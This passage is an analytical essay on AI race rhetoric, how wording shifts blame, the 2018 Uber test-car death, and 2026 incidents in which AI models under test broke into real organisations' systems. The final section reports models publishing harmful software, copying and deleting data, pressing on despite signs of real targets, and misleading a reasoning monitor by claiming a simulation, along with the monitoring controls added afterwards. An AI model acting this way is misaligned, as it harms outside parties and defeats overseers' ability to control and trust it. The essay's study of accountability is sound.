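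Bob Work's prediction about autonomous weapons at least implied that the United States would hold back if its adversaries did. A government that aims at dominance sets no such condition, because it wants to win. To defend its conduct by claiming that competition left it no choice, it would have to show that it would have accepted mutual restraint but could not get it.

The US government almost certainly understood that AI may be dangerous. The same plan recommends research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and tests of leading models for risks to national security.

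On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) lists its main elements as internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards, none of it legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that can get the leading developers to sign an accord could at least have asked them for more. Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Cooperation with the main rival is therefore possible on at least one subject, although a hotline demands much less of either side than a limit on development would.

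The usual argument against an American slowdown is that it would let China take the lead. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a long slowdown by the US alone could eliminate that lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and may also steal American methods. Less advanced American models would leave them less to copy. This effect would be strongest while China depends on American work and would fade as its own research improved, so it would reduce the loss of the American lead but not prevent it.

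Governments also influence the race by how they talk about it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), soon after China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Race talk can do harm even if no race follows, because it makes careful discussion of how to build and govern the technology look like a way of losing. It can also start a race, because a government that hears a rival announce its determination to win has reason to speed up, and its response then seems to confirm what the rival said.

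The mechanism fits the stag hunt, where the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, and an official promise to win affects those expectations. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a promise would matter much less. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer a plausible mechanism but do not measure its effect, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a speech or a strategy paper from that of the spending and export controls that accompany it. They recommend describing AI as a shared project with shared benefits, which is easy for a government to try.

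Their argument also weakens a common pattern of excuses. Companies say they must hurry because of their rivals and China, and governments say China is the reason they must not burden companies. Chinese officials can quote *Winning the Race* to justify their own haste. Each speaker may be accurately describing the pressure they face while adding to the pressure on someone else.

Lifland suggests a sequence of steps that would test a government's defence that competition left it no choice. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown on both sides. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, so the two disagree about whether the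 first step is worth its risk. But a government could seriously offer mutual limits without pausing first. If the other side refused a fair and verifiable offer, the government would have evidence for its defence.

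## Checking how wording shifts blame

Once an investigator knows who decided and what else they could have done, the wording of the findings may still change what readers conclude. The second claim in the accountability objection is that structural wording lowers blame. The LessWrong dispute over "accident" and "structural" did not settle this, but researchers have tested similar wording choices in experiments.

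### Leaving out the person who acted

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In the first, a Mrs Smith stands up from dinner, flops her napkin onto a candle, topples the candle and ignites the tablecloth. In the second, her napkin flops onto the candle, the candle topples and the tablecloth ignites. The accounts used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives, and differed only in whether they described these events as things Mrs Smith did or as things that happened around her.

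Readers of the first account gave Mrs Smith an average blame rating of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and readers of the second gave her 4.01. The difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The first group wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 in fire damage and the second wanted her to pay $689, so naming her as the agent raised the amount by 36%.

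In a second study, 179 students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs Smith. Wording still changed what they thought she should pay, from $578 to $731. That $153 difference is more than a quarter of the difference between students told that the panel blamed her very little and those told that it blamed her a lot. So wording can affect a penalty even when people already know how much blame someone else has assigned.

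The third study asked 589 online participants about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume on live television. Almost all of them already knew about the event. Some read that he "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore". About two thirds of all participants also watched the video. Timberlake's average share of the blame was 39% with the first wording and 30% with the second. Almost all of the difference shifted to chance, whose share rose from 34% to 43%. Watching the video did not remove the effect. The wording did not change how much participants blamed or fined Jackson, or how much they fined CBS, the broadcaster.

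*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) replicated the restaurant result in English, repeating the first two studies with a large American sample. In Croatian, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on the money. A finding about English sentences may therefore not apply to a debate in another language.

Cause and effect are harder to separate outside the laboratory. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it in their own words. Those who thought the person had acted on purpose were more likely to name the person as the agent. A writer who leaves out the agent may therefore sincerely believe that nobody meant any harm. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, by Zhou, Smith and Lee, examined more than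 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. Writers' use of the passive to describe their own actions differed by verdict. The wording may have influenced the verdicts, or people who have done wrong may describe it differently.

### Adding the conditions

A structural account usually does more than leave out an agent. It also adds information about the conditions in which people acted, and the closest experiments on this concern road deaths. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three news reports about the same fictional crash:

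- One centred on the pedestrian. It called the event an "accident", said a car had struck a man, and mentioned his dark clothing.
- One centred on the driver. It called the event a "crash", said the driver had struck the man, and left out the clothing.
- One kept the driver-centred wording and added the conditions. It said that pedestrian deaths in the city had risen by 20%, and that the street had fast traffic and too few lights.

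The driver-centred report reduced blame on the victim by 30%, according to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists that reprints the three texts. It also increased blame on the driver. Adding the conditions then slightly reduced blame on the driver and increased blame on "other" factors, as the researchers explain in Streetsblog USA's *Op-Ed* (2019). Critics of structural accounts would expect that shift.

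But the same information also raised support for changing the road. Gizmodo reports that 93.4% of those who read about the conditions supported changes to infrastructure, compared with 85.2% and 85.3% in the other two groups. Moving the focus from the pedestrian to the driver changed who readers blamed but had almost no effect on support for these changes, as defenders of structural accounts would also expect.

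A German version of the experiment complicates the earlier findings. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, gave 1,537 people one of three similar reports and asked them to assign shares of responsibility that added up to 100%.

| | Usual wording | Driver-centred | Driver-centred with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's responsibility | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
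| Other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |

Changing only the wording moved the driver's share of the blame by less than five points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Adding the conditions moved it further in the same direction and also raised the share given to other factors. In the American experiment, the driver's share had fallen slightly. Support for redesigning the street rose from 67% to 73% in Germany, but the difference was not statistically significant.

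The wording of the two sets of texts may explain the different results. The American report described a street with "high traffic speeds", which could make a crash there seem almost inevitable. The German report cited police measurements showing that drivers often broke the speed limit, which makes this driver look like one more offender. It also left out a sentence, present in the other two versions, saying that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian. So the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the new facts and how much from removing an excuse.

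If this explanation is right, "structural" information can lower or raise blame depending on its content. "Rivals were about to launch" describes pressure on a developer and may make its decision more forgivable, whereas "Developers in this market routinely cut their tests" describes a habit and may make the same decision look worse. A writer can include both facts when both are true.

The German figures also bear on whether stories about systems displace stories about individuals, as Maitra and colleagues suggest they do in climate debates. Because the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, the driver's and the street's could both rise only if another share fell, and the pedestrian's did. In an account of an AI harm, the user might be in the pedestrian's position, and a good structural account could shift blame from users to both the company and its incentives.

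In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) compared television news about single events with news about general conditions. He found that coverage of single events led viewers to attribute national problems such as poverty and terrorism to the conduct of private individuals. He argued that this weakens the accountability of elected officials, because viewers do not connect the problem with anything their leaders did or failed to do. On his evidence, a report about one reckless AI company might protect a legislature from blame for declining to require safety tests.

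### Describing the AI as the one who acted

In *Natural pacing through human accountability* (September 2026), Mathias Biilmann of the web company Netlify complained that people readily credit human agency for preventing disasters and working on safety, but rarely mention it when they describe bad outcomes. Instead, they talk as though the technology acted by itself. His examples were reports of AI agents attacking outside computer systems, with titles and summaries that put the agents first. He asked why nobody had written "OpenAI carried out attacks on RubyGems", a public store of software packages. He pointed out that training runs are expensive, deliberate projects run by large teams.

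He is right that such reports leave people out, but his own headline, "OpenAI carried out attacks", suggests that the company wanted them. Elsewhere in the essay he writes, more exactly, that researchers trained a system without strong enough controls to keep it off the open web. That sentence identifies an omission by particular people, which an investigator can check.

Saying "the agents did it" lowers blame for some humans but not others. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) was prompted by the sale of a portrait made with AI for $432,500 at Christie's. About 320 online participants, judging by the reported statistics, read about a similar artwork. One group read about an AI tool that a human artist used, and the other read about an AI artist that acted for itself.

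Readers of the second version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The reported statistics imply shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided the sale money, or a fine for breach of copyright, the artist's share again fell and the technologist's rose. So human-like language shifted responsibility from the person using the system to the person who built it.

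If that carries over to harmful AI products, a company that says its model "decided" to do something may draw more attention to itself as the maker. But art differs from injury, and the second version changed both the AI's behaviour and the language, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell which change mattered. And in the incidents Biilmann describes, the same company built and ran the system.

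Leaving the developer out of the story may matter more. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly", after which the AI hacks bank accounts. In one experiment, the story did not mention a developer, and participants gave the user an average blame rating of 50 out of 100 and the AI 74. In another, the AI still "took the initiative", but the story added that the developer had failed to test the system properly and that the user had left it unsupervised. Participants gave the developer 82, the AI 68 and the user 36.

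Readers who blame the machine do not necessarily pass that blame back to the company later. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as one in which an AI deletes a customer's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both their cases, 36% put some fault on the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

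One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company deploying the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This is partly arithmetic, since a participant who keeps everyone else's relative shares the same will raise all of them. Under a stricter measure that allows for this, blame still shifted to the victim or user in 27% of the judgments. When the AI is excluded, people who had blamed it can end up blaming its users, whom companies already have other ways of holding responsible.

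Credit and blame also depend on different things, which matters for Biilmann's complaint that people credit humans for successes more readily than they blame them for failures. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good result if the AI had learned from the users' own earlier work. The type of AI mostly made no significant difference to how much they blamed users for a harmful result. The experiment varied the type of AI, not the wording, so it cannot show whether Biilmann is right about how people talk.

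### The missing experiment on race wording

No known experiment gives readers the same AI harm described with and without the words "race", "competitive pressure" or "structural". The closest is another version of Carro and Lagnado's bank story, in which the developer's tests reveal that the AI can help to attack banks, but the developer releases it anyway, "prioritizing speed to market and the desire to outpace competitors". Readers gave that developer an average blame rating of 78, compared with 82 for the developer that had not tested properly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

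The comparison cannot isolate the effect of mentioning competition, because in this version the user deliberately orders the hacking and the developer knows about the danger. But it shows that a story can mention competition and still leave a developer with plenty of blame. Readers learn from the story who chose, what they knew and why they went ahead, so competition appears as a motive. They would learn none of this from the sentence "Safety was sacrificed to the race."

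The experiments on wording also measured different outcomes, and left one of them almost untouched:

| Change in the text | Blame or penalty for a person | Blame or penalty for an organisation | Support for changing rules or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the person who acted (Fausey and Boroditsky) | Up | No change in the fine for CBS | Not measured |
| Centres on the driver (Goddard and colleagues) | Up for the driver | Not measured | Almost no change for infrastructure |
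| Adds road conditions (Goddard and colleagues) | Slightly down for the driver | Not measured | Up for infrastructure |
| Adds road conditions and drops an excuse (von Schneidemesser and Caviola) | Up for the driver | Not measured | Up for police checks |
| Describes the AI as an agent (Epstein and colleagues) | Down for the artist, up for the technologist | Not measured | Not measured |

The accountability objection is mainly about companies and governments, but the middle column has only one result. That result is a poor guide because both accounts of the Super Bowl described what Timberlake did, and neither described a decision by CBS. Readers may also judge organisations and individuals by different standards. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite earlier research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors expected better conduct from corporations than from individuals.

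The claim that structural wording lowers blame is plausible but unproven for AI companies. In English, leaving out the agent lowers blame for individuals. Describing the surrounding conditions can lower or raise blame, and it often increases support for changing those conditions. A critic who objects to every mention of incentives risks losing that support.

Researchers could easily test directly whether wording shifts blame by giving every participant the same facts about a shortened safety test and varying only a summary sentence at the end. They would then ask separately about blame for the executive, blame for the company and support for a law on testing, without requiring the answers to add up to 100%.

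### From short stories to courts, regulators and voters

Participants in these studies read a few paragraphs and answered straight away. Jurors in a real trial hear two lawyers describe the same event in opposite ways, see documents, receive instructions from a judge and argue about all of it before reaching a verdict. The competing descriptions might cancel each other out, or one might prevail because a juror repeats it. Studies in which people read a short story alone cannot show which of these happens.

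In records of trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found a hint that wording shifts blame. Where the record contained "broke it", 76% of trials ended in a guilty verdict, against 70% for "it broke". The figures were 65% for "killed" and 56% for "died". But witnesses may have said "killed" more often when the defendant really had killed someone.

A small shift in blame can also have a large or small legal effect, depending on the rule. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000, and wording moves the victim's share of the fault from 49% to 51%. Under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, the victim receives $2,000 less. In an American state that bars compensation for victims with half or more of the fault, the victim receives $51,000 less. Average ratings from an experiment do not show how many real cases fall that close to a threshold.

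Unlike jurors, regulators have staff who can demand internal records and a statute that defines a breach. A company's agentless description probably matters less to an official who has the test schedule than to one who has only the press release. Wording could still influence which incidents a regulator investigates, but none of these experiments studied that.

The difference of eight percentage points in support for safer roads came from people who had just read one article, with no opponent to point out what the work would cost. Voters hear about AI for months, from trusted and untrusted sources, and have other issues to vote on. Nobody can infer from this difference how an election would go, or whether a legislator would notice.

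### One sentence, three versions

The sentence "Competitive pressure eroded safety testing" has an active verb, so an editor looking for passives would miss it. But its subject is an abstraction used in place of a person, just as the car replaces the driver in "a car hit a pedestrian". Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, a Rutgers University article about the crash experiment, remarks that no news report would say "person hit by hammer". The verb "eroded" further obscures responsibility, because erosion is a slow, natural process that nobody chooses.

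A reader can conclude from this sentence that tests became weaker and that competition had something to do with it, but cannot tell which company weakened its tests, by how much, who approved the change or whether anyone proposed something else. The sentence is also hard to prove wrong.

An angry editor might replace it with a sentence about an invented developer called Acme:

> Acme's chief executive recklessly gutted safety testing.

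The reader now knows whom to blame and concludes that a better chief executive would have prevented the harm. "Recklessly" is a judgment, and the sentence includes no facts to support it. The sentence also doesn't explain why two of Acme's rivals shortened their tests in the same spring, and it makes dismissing one person look like the obvious remedy.

A third version names the decision, the person who made it, the alternative and the pressure:

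> In March, Acme's chief executive cut the safety test from eight weeks to two, expecting a rival to launch first, and rejected the safety team's proposal to sell to 200 customers while the full test continued.

This version is longer, but an investigator could check every part of it against the test schedule, the safety team's proposal and whatever Acme knew about its rival. The reader can see that the chief executive had another option and can ask what Acme would have lost by taking it. Someone who thinks the decision was right could still accept the sentence as accurate, which is a good sign in an account that others will use to assign responsibility.

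If the only evidence for the claim about the rival is the chief executive's own statement, the sentence should read "because, the chief executive later said, a rival was about to launch". Otherwise the writer accepts competition as a defence without testing it.

One more sentence would add the structural context: "Two other developers shortened their tests that spring, and the legislature had set no minimum." A reader could then conclude that replacing Acme's chief executive would probably not be enough, and that legislators also had a decision to make. Neither conclusion weakens the claim in the first sentence.

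Writers often lack some of these facts. "Acme cut its test from eight weeks to two and has not said who approved the change" is still better than a word like "erosion", because readers learn what is missing and who could supply it. If a survey shows only that tests across the industry became shorter, a writer who names a culprit is guessing, and the honest choice is a sentence that doesn't say who acted.

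Biilmann's complaint suggests a last check, comparing how the same document describes good and bad news. For example, Acme might write "we delayed our launch to strengthen security" on one page of its annual report and "competitive pressure eroded safety testing" on another. If Acme can name itself when describing the delay, it can also write "we shortened our safety tests".

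## Two cases worked through: the Uber death of 2018 and the AI test incidents of 2026

In the Acme example, an invented executive made one decision for one stated reason. Real cases involve more people and conflicting explanations. In both cases below, companies were testing unfinished AI, and the tests affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

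The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash for 20 months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence, mostly from data the car recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
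| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and, as designed, holds back the brakes for one second |
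| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers. People at Uber therefore knew about the danger and relied on the operator to deal with it.

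Uber had limited the car's emergency braking. Its software waited one second whenever a hazard called for braking above a set limit, and it did not brake hard merely to soften a collision that braking within the limit could no longer prevent. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force, the car needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's limit and about 21 metres with the hardest braking the road surface allowed. Immediate hard braking might not have saved Herzberg, but the car would have hit her at a much lower speed.

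Second, Uber switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active and varied Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a closed track that a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

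Without Volvo's systems, the car depended heavily on its operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

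The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems. They become complacent, and the less often a system fails, the less likely they are to notice when it does. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

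Governments asked for little more. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing a self-driving car with an operator inside. The federal road safety regulator invited companies to submit assessments of their own safety, but did not require them or evaluate those it received.

### How much commercial pressure explains

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account of the crash nine months before the NTSB finished its investigation. They wrote that the engineers who turned off the emergency brake wanted to impress their new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash.

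The NTSB's findings only partly support that account. The car did detect her early, but the software recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The reasons given for limiting the brakes also differ from that account. Uber told the investigators it introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. Uber and Volvo both said that their systems conflicted, since the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. The NTSB did not discuss the new chief executive or Uber's rivals.

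Both explanations may be true, since the engineers could have worried about safety and appearances at once. A car that brakes hard for no reason makes a bad impression at a demonstration and endangers the driver behind it. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. Neither account quotes an internal document from the time of the decision, and the technical reasons in the NTSB's account came from the companies.

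The removal of the second operator is somewhat better evidence of commercial pressure. Uber told the investigators that the change let it increase the number of test cars, which is what a company in a hurry to develop its product would want. But wanting to grow faster does not mean that Uber had no choice. By November 2019 every developer testing in Pennsylvania had two people in each car, so companies could stay in the market with two, although evidence from after Herzberg's death does not show what Uber's rivals did in 2017.

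### Who could have acted differently

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then it had put the second person back in the car and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Its engineers had changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to settle which system's brake commands took priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. They had also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

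A later improvement does not always prove that a company could have acted earlier, because the company may have learned from a death how to prevent the next one. But Uber already knew enough to make two of these changes before the crash. It had used two operators until a few months earlier, and it could have reviewed recordings from cameras it already owned. These precautions would mainly have meant paying more wages and expanding the fleet somewhat more slowly, so competition does not excuse Uber for omitting either, however anxious the engineers were about their chief executive.

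The operator also had a choice, since she could have watched the road without giving anything up. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not.

The structural explanation can still be right even though the operator was at fault. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using phones, so replacing her would have left some of the danger. A second person or a live camera check would have reduced it whoever was driving. For the operator, the problem was structural, but the structure consisted largely of decisions by Uber's managers. The avalanche comparison therefore fits Uber poorly, because identifiable people had increased the danger.

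Arizona could also have chosen differently. California required a permit and had approved 62 for testing with an operator by January 2019, so a permit requirement did not drive all developers away. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Twenty months later, the state still allowed other developers to test in the way Uber had. The City of Tempe also made a change after the crash, replacing decorative bricks on the road's central strip with rocks, which are hard to walk on. The brick pattern had looked like a footpath, although signs beside it told people not to cross there.

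### Who answered for the death

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to deal with complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

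The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A reader who takes the first line of its probable-cause finding as a verdict will still conclude that the operator was mainly to blame. The term "safety culture" also obscures who decided to remove the second operator from the cars. The investigators name Uber as the company that did so, but not the manager who approved it.

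Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident", which appears on the title page of the agency's Highway Accident Report. In a separate statement included in the report, he wrote that the death was "not an accident" because it had been predictable and avoidable.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and did not disclose the terms. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. The case then returned to the original county, where a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge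 sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber paid the family, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its operation in Tempe. But no single forum both heard a full public explanation and imposed a penalty, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Uber explained itself to the NTSB, which could only make recommendations. The settlement did not require the company to explain anything in public. Prosecutors could have charged the company but decided not to. Only the person nearest the controls was convicted of a crime. She fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although she was more clearly at fault than the operators at Three Mile Island.

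In this case the structural account exposed Uber to criticism. Zwetsloot and Dafoe shifted attention from defective sensors to the company's engineers, chief executive and competitive position. The NTSB named the operator first in its statement of probable cause, but its findings about supervision and staffing gave critics more grounds to blame the company. The individual explanation, that the operator should have been watching the road, helped Uber most.

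Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account shows that structural accounts can blame a company too readily as well as too little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe never mention the operator, her phone or the absence of a second person, so a reader would not learn that somebody in the car could have prevented the death. Their account also depends on a motive that the official investigation neither confirmed nor examined.

### The test incidents of 2026

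The AI incidents of 2026 also began with tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth incident. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

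Anthropic published the most detailed account, an assessment of its four incidents, in September 2026. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack. In each exercise, a model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one.

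In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it could not abandon its task.

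### Four explanations of the same events

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and TechSpot quotes the company's phrase "failure of operational security". Anthropic still believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

That is probably right about these four cases, but misconfiguration does not explain an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

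By September Anthropic put more emphasis on the models' conduct. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. The company said its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they relied on what Claude said.

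The revised explanation goes against Anthropic's interests in one respect, because it locates the defect in a product the company sells instead of in a partner's settings. But it may also help Anthropic by drawing attention away from who connected the model to the internet, since a flaw in a model's reasoning sounds like a research problem. Anthropic calls fixing such flaws "unsettled science". It also says that most of its assessment concerns the model's alignment, not the security of the company's infrastructure.

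A third explanation is the pace of development. Anthropic wrote that monitoring becomes harder as models advance, and that it supported coordinated limits on the pace of AI partly because researchers need more time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, named two developments that had underscored "the growing risks associated with increasingly capable AI systems". They were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of OpenAI's next model. That wording is accurate, but it describes a trend, and OpenAI had trained both the models that broke in and the next one.

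Similar failures at four companies in one year suggest a common cause, and competition is one candidate. Another is that models from several developers may have become good enough at hacking at about the same time for old weaknesses in test environments to matter. Anthropic's four incidents cannot count as independent failures, because a single outside partner, which the company named in July as Irregular, built all the exercises. To show that competition contributed, an investigator would need evidence that someone dropped or shortened a check to save time, and no such evidence is known.

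The last explanation is a decision by a named company, as in Biilmann's headline about OpenAI. The facts in Anthropic's assessment support a more careful sentence:

Anthropic ran models without their usual safeguards, for 10 to 34 hours at a time, in a partner's test environment that was open to the internet. It did not tell the models which systems were off limits, and it did not discover a January break-in until August.

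Anthropic disclosed every fact in that sentence, but readers have to put the facts together themselves. The sentence is consistent with the other explanations. A misconfiguration gave the models access, the models caused harm by how they used it, and the company had chosen the conditions that made both possible. A finding of negligence would require more evidence of what Anthropic knew and what precautions were normal at the time.

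### What the companies changed, and what that suggests

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's controls at each stage from research to public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

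Anthropic likewise introduced closer monitoring and stricter requirements for partners that test models without safeguards. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. A separate type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted as true the model's claim to be in a simulation. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

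As with Uber, these changes raise the question of what the companies could have done earlier. A test environment that the model cannot leave is an obvious precaution for a hacking exercise, and Anthropic had intended to have one. Checking that the connection was closed would presumably have taken little effort. Live monitoring may have been harder, since engineers had to build it and know what to look for. Anyone assessing how much choice the companies had should therefore judge each precaution separately, asking when it became available and why nobody used it sooner.

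Competition is a poor excuse for failing to check a connection, unless a deadline left no time for it. It more plausibly explains why companies did not take steps that would have delayed a whole programme, such as waiting to train stronger models until monitoring had improved. But the companies' pauses in 2026 show that they could take even some of those steps.

### The European investigations

Nobody outside the companies has yet announced a penalty for the incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers since August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says Euronews reported that the office had judged the documents the companies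 volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Each company could face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

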